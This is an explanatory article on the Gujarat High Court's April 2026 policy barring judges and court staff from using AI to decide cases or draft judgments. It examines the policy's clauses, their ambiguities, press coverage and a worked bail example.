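# The Gujarat High Court's ban on AI in adjudication and judgment drafting

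## What did the Gujarat High Court publish in April 2026, and why?

On 4 April 2026 the High Court of Gujarat, the highest court of a state of more than 60 million people in western India, published a "Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration" (the Policy). It forbids judges and court staff from using AI to decide cases, carry out legal reasoning or draft judgments, and it makes each judge personally responsible for every order issued in the judge's name. It still allows AI for legal research, translation, scheduling and some other uses. The High Court wrote the Policy mainly for trial judges, and the Policy's force depends on the authority an Indian High Court has over the trial courts below it.

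### A High Court and its trial courts

India has a single hierarchy of courts, unlike the United States, which has separate federal and state systems. The Supreme Court in New Delhi is at the top. The 25 High Courts are below it, and most of them serve a single state. Each High Court sits above a district judiciary, the trial courts where most cases start and finish. According to *Court system in India*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, each district has a district court for civil matters and a sessions court for criminal ones, with sub-judges and magistrates under them.

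Most of India's pending cases are in the trial courts. In July 2026 the government told parliament that 56.4 million cases were pending across the country, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). More than 49.9 million were in the subordinate courts, about 6.5 million in the High Courts and 92,755 in the Supreme Court, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases*. Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* reported that 81,275 trial-court cases were more than three decades old. By November the national total had reached 58 million, and more than 7,300 posts in the district judiciary were vacant, as Mohanty (2026) reported in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*. Judges with this backlog have an obvious reason to use a program that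 drafts a passable order in seconds.

A High Court hears appeals from these courts and also runs them. Article 227 of the Constitution gives it supervision of every court and tribunal in its territory, with power to make rules and prescribe forms for them. Article 235 adds control of the district courts, including the postings, promotions and leave of their judges. High Courts also run the selection of district judges. The Gujarat High Court can therefore overturn a civil judge's ruling and also decides that judge's next posting. The Supreme Court hears appeals from the High Courts but has no matching power of superintendence over them, and WIPO describes the two as equal in constitutional status.

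### Orders, judgments and generative AI

The ban covers drafting both orders and judgments, but the Policy defines neither word. The usual distinction comes from India's Code of Civil Procedure of 1908, which defines a judgment as the judge's statement of the grounds for a decision. An order is the formal expression of any decision that is not a decree, the ruling that conclusively settles the parties' rights. In everyday speech, the judgment is the long reasoned document at the end of a case, and orders are the rulings along the way that, for example, adjourn a hearing, freeze a bank account until trial, or grant or refuse bail. Many orders take a line or two, and a trial judge may sign dozens in a day. Others need reasons, and a bail order can decide whether someone awaiting trial spends the next year in prison.

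Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to a request. The Policy's examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Generative AI that produces text relies on a large language model, which has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to compose its answer piece by piece. The resulting text can be fluent but false. Plausible but false output is called a hallucination, and its notorious form in legal work is the invented precedent, where a correctly formatted citation gives party names, a year, a volume and a page for a case that no court ever decided. In Indian law this is worse than an ordinary factual error because the rulings of higher courts bind lower ones, so a trial judge who follows an invented precedent is applying a rule that no court laid down. Clause 10 of the Policy therefore warns users that correct formatting is no evidence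 that a citation exists.

### The launch and the document

The High Court launched the Policy at its annual conference of district judges, held in its auditorium in Ahmedabad on 4 and 5 April. LiveLaw's *Annual Conference Of District Judiciary Judges To Be Held* (2026) reported that about 575 judicial officers (in Indian usage, normally judges of the district judiciary) were expected in the hall, with the rest following by video from their districts. The 103 newly appointed civil judges were to attend on the first day, and the first working session was on the AI policy and digital tools. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Justice Vikram Nath To Attend Inaugural Session* (2026) listed the Policy among several launches, including free electronic certified copies and a community mediation scheme.

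Justice Vikram Nath of the Supreme Court unveiled the Policy on the Saturday, as Prasad (2026) reported that afternoon in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. According to his official biography, the Supreme Court of India's *Justice Vikram Nath*, he became Chief Justice of the Gujarat High Court in 2019 and, in that role, was the first head of an Indian High Court to introduce live-streaming of proceedings. Since May 2025 he has chaired the Supreme Court's e-Committee, which oversees information technology across the Indian courts. Clause 13 makes the Policy subject to any direction on AI from the Supreme Court or the e-Committee. In June 2026 the Supreme Court published its own draft regulations for comment, as Bakshi (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*.

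The Policy is an administrative document, not a statute passed by a legislature or a precedent set by judges deciding a case. The Universidad de los Andes' *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*, a register of public-sector AI rules, classes it as an internal policy, mandatory and in force. The Policy binds people who work in or for the courts, from judicial officers to interns and para-legal volunteers, but not the lawyers and litigants who appear before them. Breaching it counts as misconduct. TaxGuru, a tax and law website that reprinted the full text, counted it as the second such policy from an Indian High Court, after Kerala's in July 2025.

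In the preamble, the High Court cites Article 227 and Article 225 as the sources of its power. Article 225 preserves the High Courts' older powers, including the power to make rules of court. The High Court does not cite Article 235, which gives it control over judges' careers. Formal rules under Article 227 need the prior approval of the state's Governor, but the text mentions no such approval, and the High Court called the document a policy.

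Clause 8 contains the core of the ban. It bars anyone covered by the Policy from using AI, "directly or indirectly", for any aspect of a judicial decision, including interpreting facts, applying law, weighing arguments, sentencing, bail, interim orders and final judgment. AI may not sort or summarise evidence either. It also may not compose a judgment, even if a judge reviews the text afterwards. Many rules on AI rely on a human in the loop, a person who must check the output and make the final decision, but the High Court does not accept that safeguard as enough for a judgment written by AI.

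Most of the press called this a ban. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court bans use of AI by judges, court staff* applied the word to "judicial work", while Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* applied it only to decisions. Scroll's wording is more accurate because clause 7 permits the use of AI for legal research, which is ordinarily considered judicial work. The clause also permits machine translation, transcription of hearings and even improving the language of a draft judgment, and it requires human checking for all these uses. A report by the news agency PTI, carried as ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026), covered both the prohibited and permitted uses, though its headline mentioned only the prohibitions.

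### The High Court's reasons

The High Court gives its reasons mostly in the first three clauses of the Policy. Nearly all of its reasons are predictions about what goes wrong when judges rely on AI. One is a claim about who is entitled to judge, which would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

The court's first prediction concerns the judges. In Clause 1.1, it welcomes a new generation of "young, dynamic, and techno-savvy judicial officers" but treats their ease with digital tools as a hazard. It warns that unchecked use carries a grave risk of gradual over-reliance and "less use of human mind". This reason is the most specific to Gujarat, and it suited the launch, where more than a hundred new civil judges were invited to hear the Policy introduced. The court infers the danger from young judges' habits and offers no survey or incident to show that they rely on AI more than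 older judges do, or check it less.

The introduction mentions hidden biases and "unintended biased decision making", and clause 3.5 lists biases of gender, religion, caste, ethnicity and socio-economic status. The worry is that a model can absorb prejudices from the text it is trained on and reproduce them in neutral-sounding prose. Judges have prejudices too, but they have to give reasons in public and a higher court can examine those reasons, whereas the High Court fears that AI will produce what it calls "unverifiable outputs".

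In clause 1.2 of the Policy, the High Court refers to documented instances, in India and abroad, of fictitious AI-generated judgments that led to findings of misconduct, and to judicial warnings against unverified citations. It names none of them, but concludes that a "restrictive stance" is necessary. A narrower rule, checking every citation against the law reports, would also address this danger. Clause 10 already contains that rule, so the wider ban needs some reason beyond false citations.

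The most practical worry is confidentiality. The Policy defines a public AI tool as one open to anybody, where the provider may store what users type, train a model on it or disclose it to others. Court files contain witnesses' names, medical records and privileged letters between lawyer and client, none of which should be typed into such a service. A judge who pastes a witness statement into a free chatbot has passed it to a company the court doesn't control. The danger depends on the service and its contract, so the Policy relaxes the rules for an enterprise AI tool, meaning one supplied under a contract that restricts what the provider may do with the data, if the High Court has approved it.

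The court also fears a "subtle erosion" of public faith in adjudication as a human activity, which is a separate concern from wrong decisions. A litigant who loses a land dispute and suspects that a chatbot wrote the judgment may feel cheated even if the result was right, and better software might not remove that suspicion.

These reasons rest on a claim about who is entitled to judge. According to clause 1.2, weighing evidence, interpreting the law, applying it to the facts, exercising discretion and giving reasons belong "exclusively to the domain of the human mind". On this view, justice is administered by accountable people acting from conscience under the law. The court presents this as a constitutional mandate, and the preamble invokes the right to a fair hearing under Article 21, but the Policy reads as a statement of what judging is, with no extended argument from the constitutional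 text or case law.

The document's tone varies. In the introduction, the High Court calls for an "ultra-strict" policy and says that even a marginal expansion of AI's role would endanger judicial integrity. Shortly afterwards, in the preamble, it describes AI as a "decision-support" tool that could improve the speed and quality of justice.

### What the two senior judges said

Justice Nath mostly favoured technology in his speech at the launch. According to PTI's account, published by DT Next as *Justice delivery system must continuously evolve with changing societal needs*, he called digital transformation a "structural necessity" and praised SUVAS, the Supreme Court's AI translation software for judicial documents. He said AI could be used in case management, legal research and transcription. But he had reservations about its use in adjudication, which he said requires empathy and fairness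 "that cannot be reduced to algorithmic outputs", a milder form of the Policy's argument from conscience.

News Arena's *Judge must be guided by conscience, not algorithms* (2026) evidently covers the same speech but places it at an event of the Gujarat Legal Services Authority, whose mediation scheme was also launched at the conference. It reports that Justice Nath also warned that algorithmic systems may reproduce the biases in their data, and said that AI should assist judges without replacing them. The headline's reference to algorithms comes from News Arena's quotation of his closing words; PTI's quotation of the same passage mentions conscience and duty but not algorithms. Both outlets quote him on AI and judging in general, not on the Policy's individual clauses.

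The Chief Justice of the Gujarat High Court, Sunita Agarwal, gave a fuller explanation four weeks later, on 2 May, at a national conclave on technology and judicial education in Sikkim. According to LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026), she said that the High Court had adopted the Policy "not with an approach to prohibit or ban AI" but to prevent anything that might erode public trust or leave decision-making vulnerable. She called the Policy "only a start", made in a guarded way.

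The Chief Justice also put one of the Policy's reasons more sharply than the Policy does. She said that everyone worries about AI giving wrong answers, but the bigger risk comes when it keeps meeting expectations: "We slowly stop questioning and double checking it." Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. If false citations were the main problem, fewer hallucinations would weaken the case for a ban. On her account, a more reliable tool is more dangerous because it gives a busy judge less reason to check its output. She also said that letting AI influence a judge's reasoning, however certain the AI may be, is itself contrary to judicial independence.

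She was much more supportive of using AI in the registry, the office that receives and processes filings. She suggested that AI could check new cases against uniform standards, flag defects early enough for lawyers to correct them, and show where cases are getting stuck. She thought the natural place to begin was e-filing and case-management software.

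## What does the Policy forbid, and what does it still allow?

Most of the Policy's working rules are in clauses 6 to 10. Clause 6 defines terms, clause 7 lists the permitted uses, clause 8 lists the prohibited ones, and clauses 9 and 10 add conditions on confidentiality and checking. The full text, reprinted by TaxGuru, shows that the ban is wider than the headlines suggested in some places and narrower in others. For example, a clerk may not use AI to correct the grammar of an internal note, but a judge may ask a chatbot how the courts have interpreted a statute.

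### What counts as AI

Clause 6 defines AI as any machine-based system that can generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or content from data, using objectives that people have set. Besides chatbots, the tools listed in clause 5.4 include legal research platforms, machine translation, speech-to-text systems, summarisers, predictive software that assesses risk or schedules cases, and any AI feature embedded in a word processor, spreadsheet or email program. A clerk who accepts a sentence suggested by an email program is therefore using AI under the Policy, perhaps without noticing. The rules also apply to personal phones, browser extensions and work done at home (clauses 5.2 and 5.3).

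The definition of AI-generated content is just as broad. It covers any output that an AI system produced "entirely or substantially", even if a person edited it afterwards. If a research assistant asks Claude for two paragraphs on the time limits for bringing a lawsuit and then rewrites every sentence, the paragraphs still count as AI-generated, because the test is how the text originated. The High Court does not define "substantially" or say how much rewriting would make the text the assistant's own.

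Clause 10(6) is looser about authorship. It lets users present AI-generated text in a court document as their own work once they have substantially reviewed and edited it and taken responsibility for it. The two provisions are compatible, though awkwardly, because the assistant may sign the note but must still check it as AI output.

### How the lists fit together

Clause 7 makes every permission subject to the confidentiality rules in clause 9 and the checks in clause 10. Clause 8 begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Policy" and calls its prohibitions absolute, so a task that appears to fall under both clauses is prohibited.

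| Task | Status | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding any issue, including bail, sentence and interim orders | Forbidden, 8(1) and 8(2) | Extends to indirect use |
| Composing a judgment or final order | Forbidden, 8(4) | A judge's later review makes no difference |
| Sorting, summarising or weighing evidence | Forbidden, 8(3) | Extends to approved enterprise tools |
| Drafting, correcting or summarising office notes | Forbidden, 8(9) | Extends to approved enterprise tools |
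| Entering case information into a public AI tool | Forbidden, 8(5) and 9.2 | Clause 9.2 exempts publicly available court documents |
| Legal research | Allowed, 7.2 | User checks every authority against its full text |
| Improving the wording or outline of a judgment | Allowed within limits, 7.3 | Reasoning stays the judge's own |
| Translating documents | Allowed, 7.4 | Qualified translator or competent judge verifies |
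| Transcribing hearings | Allowed, 7.4 | Judicial officer reviews and certifies |
| Scheduling and allocating cases | Allowed, 7.5 | Anonymised metadata only |
| Circulars and notices | Allowed, 7.1 | Public information only |

Some uses are on neither the forbidden list nor the allowed list. Clause 1.2 suggests that these are forbidden too, since it permits AI "solely" for distributing work among judges and for legal research. But this clause, which is in the introduction, can't be applied literally, because clause 7 also allows translation, transcription and computer programming. The gap affects the registry because clause 7.5 allows the automated extraction of case metadata but does not mention the automated scrutiny of filings, which Chief Justice Agarwal favoured in the May speech LiveLaw reported. A registrar who wanted such a system would be wise to get the High Court's approval first.

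### Deciding, reasoning and research

Clause 8(1) bans the use of AI at every stage of reaching a decision. A judge may not ask a chatbot whether the tenant's account is more plausible than the landlord's, whether the proven facts amount to cheating, or what sentence to give a particular thief. A judge also may not use software that scores a bail applicant's risk of absconding. The words "directly or indirectly" extend the ban to less obvious help. A judge who asks a chatbot only for the factors in favour of bail, and then follows them, has still used AI for an aspect of the decision. The same is true if a clerk asks the chatbot and gives the judge the list.

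Clause 8(2) largely overlaps with clause 8(1) but sets a different threshold. It forbids using AI to determine or "substantially influence" a finding of fact, a finding of law or an operative order (the part of a ruling that sets out what must happen). The word "substantially" implies that a small influence is acceptable, but clause 8(1) forbids even indirect use, so the milder threshold has no effect.

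This mismatch matters because the High Court also permits AI for legal research, in generous terms. Clause 7.2 allows AI to find and analyse judgments, identify precedents, interpret statutes and extract the *ratio decidendi*, the rule on which a decision rests and which binds later courts. It also allows "any preparatory intellectual work supporting adjudication". But legal research is meant to influence findings of law. If a program finds the precedent that settles a lawsuit, it has influenced the ruling indirectly, and probably substantially. Read literally, clause 8 would therefore prohibit most of what clause 7.2 allows.

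The High Court almost certainly did not mean that, since it endorses AI research in the introduction, the guiding principles and clause 7. A more workable reading is that the program may find and explain the law, but the judge must read the authorities, rely on them rather than on the program, and apply them without its help. A judge could then ask it what the courts have held about late appeals, which is research, but not whether to excuse this appellant's eleven-month delay, which is adjudication.

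Many real questions fall between research and adjudication. A judge who asks for cases in which a parent's illness caused an eleven-month delay is nominally doing research, but has given the program most of the relevant facts, and the answer may well favour one party. The Policy has no worked examples to help a judge with such a query.

### Composing a judgment

Clause 8(4) bans any judgment, final order or binding ruling that AI has generated or "substantially" composed. A judge may not give a program the pleadings and some notes and then sign the judgment it produces, even after reading it carefully. Clause 7.3 covers help with the language or structure of a judge's own draft, but the boundary between the two clauses is hard to draw.

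Clause 8(8) forbids sharing AI-generated content that mimics or claims to represent a judge's official reasoning or language without the judge's authorisation. It is aimed at people around the judge, such as an assistant who has studied the judge's past rulings and could easily produce a convincing imitation with a chatbot. The exception for authorised content is odd, because it suggests that a judge could approve the circulation of imitation reasoning. Even with that approval, the bans on AI reasoning and AI-written judgments elsewhere in clause 8 would still apply.

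### Evidence

The evidence ban in clause 8(3) is, in practice, the strictest part of the Policy. It forbids using AI to assess credibility or filter evidence for relevance, and also to sort, classify or organise evidence or summarise testimony. A clerk with 400 exhibits in a property dispute may not use AI to group them by type or put them in date order. A judge resuming a trial after six months may not use it to summarise what the witnesses said or list where they contradict each other.

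There is a good argument for treating summaries this way. A judge who reads ten pages instead of 300 sees only what the program selected, and may never learn that it dropped a hesitation or a qualified answer. Relevance filtering carries the same risk. The High Court does not spell out this argument. Clause 1.1 only lists "evidence evaluation" among the things technology must never be involved in. The argument is weaker for clerical sorting, where the ban slows the work and protects little. Putting bank statements in date order requires no view about who is telling the truth, and a person can spot a mistake quickly.

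The ban also does not cover the police or prosecutors. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026), Indian police use AI-enhanced analysis of CCTV footage, and prosecutors use AI to help analyse witness testimony. AI may therefore have helped to select, enhance or organise evidence before it reaches a Gujarat courtroom, and clause 8(3) does not require the judge to ask whether it did. The judge's staff, however, are not allowed to use a similar tool to test the prosecution's account of what a witness said.

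Clause 8(6) also forbids using AI to generate, fabricate, embellish or alter evidence. Fabricating evidence would be grave misconduct for a court official even without the Policy. The words "embellish" and "alter" could have more effect, since they might cover a clerk who uses AI to sharpen a blurred photograph before showing it to the judge.

### Office notes

Clause 8(9) forbids using AI to draft, correct or summarise "any office note or submission". An office note is a short internal document that staff in Indian public offices commonly use to put a matter before a superior. It sets out the background and often proposes what to do. PTI's report, carried by ThePrint, included the same prohibition, which confirms the wording in the reprinted text.

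Under clause 7.3, a judge may use AI to fix typing errors in a draft judgment, but under clause 8(9), a clerk may not do the same in an office note about replacing printers. The clerk may have to switch off a grammar checker, since the Policy covers AI features in word processors. The High Court gives no reason for the ban. It may be concerned about confidentiality, because office notes may discuss pending cases or staff matters, but the ban also covers secure tools. It may also want officials to think through their own recommendations, which would explain the ban on using AI to draft and summarise notes, but hardly the ban on using it to correct them.

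The word "submission" is also ambiguous. It may mean a note that a clerk submits to a superior, but in court it more often means a party's argument, and clause 6 lists a "written submission" among court documents. If the Policy uses the wider meaning, nobody at the court may use AI to summarise the arguments that lawyers file.

That would be hard to reconcile with clause 10(7), which covers the use of AI to prepare research notes, legal briefs and bench memos. A bench memo prepares a judge for a hearing and normally summarises both sides' arguments. The clause requires the responsible officer to document the use of AI "in the record", without specifying whether that means the case file, which the parties can usually inspect, or an internal file.

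### Checking what the tool produces

Clause 8(7) forbids anyone to use an AI-generated citation or statutory provision without verifying it in an authoritative source. The Policy's examples of such sources include the law-report databases AIJEL, SCC Online and AIR, the Supreme Court's website and official gazettes. Clause 10(1) also requires the user to check citations, provisions and legal propositions against the full text of the judgment or statute. Confirming that a case exists is therefore not enough, because a chatbot can cite a real judgment for a rule the judges never stated. A user may start research with an AI-generated list of cases, but under clause 7.2 the list is no substitute for a comprehensive search of the databases.

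Clause 10(3) is equally strict about AI summaries. An officer who relies on one must read the original document before acting on the summary, which removes most of the time it would save. The officer could still use summaries to decide which of several judgments to read first, but arguably not to skip one, since setting a document aside also means acting on its summary.

Clause 3.6 also requires users to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations before they use it, and the Gujarat State Judicial Academy is to help with regular training. The High Court requires no test or certificate, so users decide for themselves whether they know enough.

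### Translation, transcription and case allocation

Clause 7.4 permits machine translation if a qualified translator, or a judge competent in the language, verifies the result before anyone relies on it. Clause 10(4) requires verification by a person competent in the source language but does not mention qualifications. Since clause 7 is subject to clause 10, the cautious course is to satisfy both. Translation is routine in Gujarat, where much of the trial-court record is in Gujarati and the High Court works in English. The time saved depends on how much faster a translator can correct a machine translation than write a new one.

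The High Court treats transcription similarly. A judicial officer must review and certify an AI transcript of a hearing before it is used. Permitting transcription could matter a great deal to trial judges because speech-to-text software replaces dictation to stenographers and typists, which took a lot of time and often several rounds of correction, as ThePrint reported in an article on Adalat AI, a transcription tool for Indian courts. The Kerala High Court has made that tool compulsory for recording witness testimony in its district courts. Gujarat permits transcription but does not require it, and clause 8(3) forbids using software to shorten the transcribed testimony.

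AI may also help to schedule cases, prepare the cause list (the list of cases a judge will hear that day) and suggest how to share cases fairly among judges. For these jobs clause 7.5 allows only anonymised metadata, such as the type of case, indicators of its complexity, judges' workloads and how quickly they finish cases. This restriction is meant to make it harder for the program to favour a party, since the choice of judge can affect the outcome. But in a small district with only one large insolvency or one notorious murder trial, the case type alone may reveal which case it is. A person must also approve the program's suggestions, because clause 3.2 forbids any autonomous or unreviewed action by AI.

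The remaining permissions are minor. Staff may use AI to write code for the IT department, prepare training presentations and templates, produce statistics from the courts' case database, and draft circulars and notices whose contents are already public.

### What may go into which tool

Whether anyone can use these permissions often depends on clause 9, which separates public AI tools from enterprise ones. With a public tool, such as the free version of a chatbot, users may do only general research and administrative work unconnected to any case. Clause 8(5) lists what they must keep out of it:

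- names and identifying details of parties, witnesses and advocates
- details of pending proceedings and unreported orders
- privileged communications and confidential legal strategies
- sensitive personal data
- evidence and documents filed in a case

A judge who enters a description of a pending dispute breaks the rule even if the parties are called "A" and "B", because the description contains details of the proceedings. A clerk who pastes a filed affidavit into a free translation website also breaks the rule, even though clause 7.4 permits machine translation.

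Taken literally, the rule on names would also obstruct ordinary research. Indian cases are named after the parties, so anyone who types the title of a famous 1973 constitutional ruling, *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, into a chatbot has entered a party's name. Clause 9.2 exempts court documents that are already publicly available, but clause 8 overrides clause 9 and contains no such exception. The High Court presumably had in mind the parties to unreported or pending cases, but the Policy does not make that clear.

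For case-specific work, a court generally needs an enterprise AI tool that the High Court has approved under clause 9.3. The Policy names no approved product. It also has no category for a system that a court runs on its own servers with no outside provider, though this could be the safest arrangement for confidential files. Such a system is not open to the public, so it isn't a public AI tool, but it also lacks the data processing agreement that the definition of an enterprise tool requires.

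Even in an approved enterprise tool, users may not enter the identity of a witness in a pending criminal case, information under a court's confidentiality order, or biometric and health data. This seriously limits the permission to transcribe hearings. Witnesses ordinarily give their names at the start of their testimony, so a clerk in a criminal trial would have to start the software afterwards, and someone might still repeat the name. A doctor describing the victim's injuries in an assault case would be giving health data throughout. On a literal reading, the court could not use AI to transcribe that testimony or to translate the medical report behind it. Claims for compensation after road accidents would raise the same difficulty.

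The exact extent of this restriction is unclear because the High Court relied on legal definitions that don't exist. Clause 8(5.4) refers to "sensitive personal data" and clause 9.3 to "Special Category Personal Data", both as defined in the Government of India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. The Act defines neither term, only "personal data", which under section 2 means any data about an identifiable individual. Nath and Dhar note in *An Analysis of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act* that the Act does not explicitly distinguish sensitive data, unlike the first draft bill of 2019.

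Clause 8(5.4) gives health, financial, biometric and caste-related information as examples, so all of these must stay out of public tools. Clause 9.3 names only biometric and health data, along with the undefined "special category". It is therefore unclear whether a clerk may enter a litigant's caste or bank records into an approved enterprise tool. Caste can be central to a case about an atrocity or a reserved public job, and bank records are common evidence in commercial disputes.

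Clause 9.4 requires AI users to comply with the Act "as and when it comes into force". Parts of the Act, including the definitions, came into force on 13 November 2025, almost five months before the High Court published the Policy. Most of the duties on those who handle personal data start in May 2027. Section 17 will exempt courts from most of these duties when the processing is "necessary" for a judicial function, but they will still have to take reasonable security safeguards.

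For now, therefore, the Policy's confidentiality rules protect litigants more than the Act does. The Act's exemption may prove narrower than it looks, because the Act does not define what makes processing necessary, and a court that feeds a file into translation software could have given it to a human translator. If the software is only a convenience, the court will owe litigants the Act's ordinary duties, including the duty to tell each affected person about a data breach.

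## Where does polishing a judgment end and writing it begin?

Clause 7.3 of the Policy allows judges in Gujarat to use AI to improve the "language, structure, and clarity" of a judgment they have drafted, but clause 8(1) bans any use of AI for "order drafting" or "judgment preparation". Rewording a draft is part of drafting it, so at least one of these clauses must be narrower than its wording suggests.

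Clause 3.1, one of the guiding principles, bans AI only from "substantive order drafting". In the text TaxGuru reprinted, clause 8(1) opens with the same sentence but omits "substantive". The High Court may have dropped the word to make clause 8(1) stricter than the principle, or the omission may be a copying error. The Policy does not explain the difference.

The press reported both versions of the ban. Prasad quoted "substantive order drafting" and listed drafting help among the permitted uses. PTI's report in ThePrint had "order drafting" without "substantive", and Bar and Bench likewise described a ban on using AI to draft orders.

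### Does clause 8 cancel the drafting permissions?

On a strict reading, clause 8 bars the use of AI even to outline a judgment. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision", a phrase Indian drafters use to settle conflicts between provisions. The words "judgment preparation" are broad enough to cover an outline, and "directly or indirectly" leaves little room for harmless help. The strict reading also fits the opening of clause 3, where the High Court confines AI to "the narrowest conceivable role" and describes that role as allocating cases and researching legal principles, without mentioning drafting.

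If clause 8(1) forbids all AI involvement in drafting, clause 7.3 has almost no effect. Clause 7.3 permits the use of AI to improve the language of a draft, generate an outline and check for typing errors. Indian courts generally avoid interpreting a legal text in a way that makes part of it pointless.

If clause 8(1) excluded every kind of drafting, clause 8(4)'s narrower ban on AI generating or "substantially" composing a judgment would be pointless too. Clause 10(6) also sets conditions for putting AI-generated text into a court document, which the Policy defines to include orders and judgments.

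### Can the line run between form and content?

A more lenient reading takes the ban to cover only substantive drafting. Judges then could not use AI for the content of an order (the findings, the legal analysis and the result) but could use it for the form, such as grammar and sentence structure. Clause 8(1) gives this some support, because its list of banned activities ends with "any substantive adjudicatory process", which suggests that the earlier items are also substantive. Clause 7.3 draws a similar line by allowing language help only if the "substantive legal analysis and reasoning" remains entirely the judge's. The Universidad de los Andes register also summarises the ban as covering the "substantive drafting of judgments". Its summary has no legal authority, but it shows that an outside reader can easily reach this interpretation.

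The obvious objection is that clause 8(1) does not contain the word, but the omission could plausibly be accidental. Lawyers normally assume that a drafter who uses a word in one clause and omits it from another did so on purpose. That assumption is weaker for the Policy than for a carefully drafted statute, because the High Court also relied on definitions in the data protection Act that do not exist.

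Chief Justice Agarwal's speech in May leaves unclear whether judges may use AI to polish a judgment. She said the High Court did not set out to ban AI, which favours the lenient reading. But LiveLaw also reported her view that AI is better suited to "non-adjudicatory functions", and polishing a judgment hardly fits that description.

The lenient reading is better, mainly because it gives every clause an effect. But it still doesn't clearly mark where polishing ends, because wording and content are hard to separate in a judgment. Suppose a judge's draft on bail contains the sentence "The applicant drove the truck for the owner, and he knew about the parcel." A program asked to make this clearer has to settle whether "he" is the applicant or the owner. If it writes "the applicant knew", it has made a finding of fact that could keep someone in prison. Or suppose the draft mentions that another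 accused person is already out on bail, and the program adds that the applicant deserves the same treatment "on the ground of parity". Parity is a familiar argument in Indian bail cases, but this judge had not relied on it. A judge who read the new version quickly could mistake either change for ordinary polish.

Help with structure is riskier than help with wording because an outline determines which issues the judgment will address, and in what order. If the outline of a bail order has a heading for the seriousness of the offence but none for the time already spent in custody, it omits an argument for release. Clause 7.3 requires "full judicial review and rewriting" of an outline, a stricter condition than it sets for language edits, but a judge can rewrite every heading without noticing that one is missing.

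Clauses 7.3 and 8(4) are also mismatched because the permission in clause 7.3 depends on who did the reasoning, while the ban in clause 8(4) depends on who composed the text. A judge could set out every finding and reason in rough notes and have a program turn them into finished prose. The reasoning would be entirely the judge's, but the program would have composed the judgment, which clause 8(4) forbids.

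The judge therefore needs to write a real draft first, though the Policy does not specify how complete it must be. A cautious judge would write out each finding and reason in full sentences, ask the program only for corrections, and compare the two versions line by line. That would take time, and a judge with a heavy caseload might reasonably decide that the unpolished draft was good enough.

### Interpreting the law and applying it

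The distinction between form and content doesn't show where to draw the line in legal research, because the meaning of a statute is plainly content. Clause 7.2 lets judges use AI for "statutory interpretation" and for extracting the *ratio decidendi* of earlier rulings, but clause 1.2 reserves the interpretation of law for the human mind.

Clauses 3.1 and 8(1) are drafted more carefully than the introduction. They keep AI out of the "application of law" and the "interpretation of facts", but they do not list the interpretation of law. This supports letting a judge ask AI what a provision means, but not how it applies to the case.

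The line between researching the law and applying it can be thin, as India's Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances Act of 1985 shows. If the prosecutor opposes bail for a serious drug offence, the court may grant it only where there are "reasonable grounds for believing" that the accused is not guilty. Under clause 7.2, a judge may ask an AI tool how the Supreme Court has interpreted those words, but not whether a particular driver's denial meets the test, because clause 8(1) forbids using AI to apply the law. Yet the answer to the permitted question may decide the case. If the tool describes a very demanding standard and the judge accepts it, a driver with a plausible but unproven story stays in jail.

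Extracting a ratio raises the same problem. Judges seldom label the binding part of their reasoning, and lawyers often argue about how broadly to state it. A tool might report that an earlier court granted bail because the trial was delayed, when the court had stressed that the prosecution caused the delay. The broader version would help many more applicants. Clause 10(1) offers some protection because it requires the judge to check the proposition against the full text of the ruling. But a judge who has already read the tool's summary may find it hard to read the ruling afresh.

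### One bail application, step by step

Suppose a truck driver accused of carrying a large quantity of drugs has spent fourteen months in jail and now asks a sessions court in Gujarat for bail. The truck's owner, also accused, is already out on bail. The police report is in Gujarati, and the judge intends to write the order in English.

The application first needs a hearing date. Clause 7.5 allows AI to help with scheduling and the cause list, provided the software uses only anonymised metadata and an officer approves the result.

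Next, the judge wants the police report in English. Clause 7.4 permits machine translation if a competent person checks it. But the report is a document filed in a case, so clause 8(5) bars entering it into any public translation site. Even with an approved enterprise tool, the staff must first remove the witnesses' names, because clause 9.3 excludes witness identities in pending criminal cases. The rule is clear but inconvenient, because someone has to go through the whole Gujarati report before it can be machine-translated.

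The file also contains long witness statements, and the judge would like a summary. Clause 8(3) forbids AI "summarization of depositions/testimony". The witnesses may have spoken only to the police so far, and a statement to the police is not strictly testimony. But the clause also forbids using AI to organise evidentiary material or for "any task involving evaluation or categorization of proof", which closes most of that gap. The safe reading is that AI may not summarise the statements, whichever tool the judge has. Clause 10(3) allows for AI summaries if the officer reads the original, but clause 8 overrides it.

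The judge then looks for precedents on delay and bail in drug cases. Clause 7.2 permits this, and a general question may go to a public tool. Whether AI is allowed becomes less clear as the question gets closer to the driver's case. Once the judge adds the fourteen months, the truck and the owner's release, the query contains case-related information, which clause 9.2 bars from public tools. The query may also involve "bail/sentencing considerations", and clause 8(1) forbids any use of AI for those.

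Asking AI to outline the order is the most doubtful step. The strict reading of clause 8 forbids it. Even the lenient reading does not clearly allow it, because clause 7.3 permits an outline "for a judgment or opinion", while its permission for language help expressly includes orders. Indian lawyers normally call a bail ruling an order. The High Court may not have meant anything by the difference, but a judge who wants to stay within the text would be safer writing the outline without AI.

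Suppose a judge has written a draft and wants AI to improve the English. Clause 7.3 allows this for draft orders on the lenient reading, but not on the strict one. The rules on which tool the judge may use are much clearer. The draft contains details of a pending proceeding and is itself an unreported order, and clause 8(5) bars both from public AI tools. The exception in clause 9.2 for publicly available documents does not help, because an order normally becomes public only after the judge has finished with it. The judge therefore may not paste the draft into a free chatbot, even to correct punctuation. The judge may use only an approved enterprise tool, and must remove the witnesses' names first.

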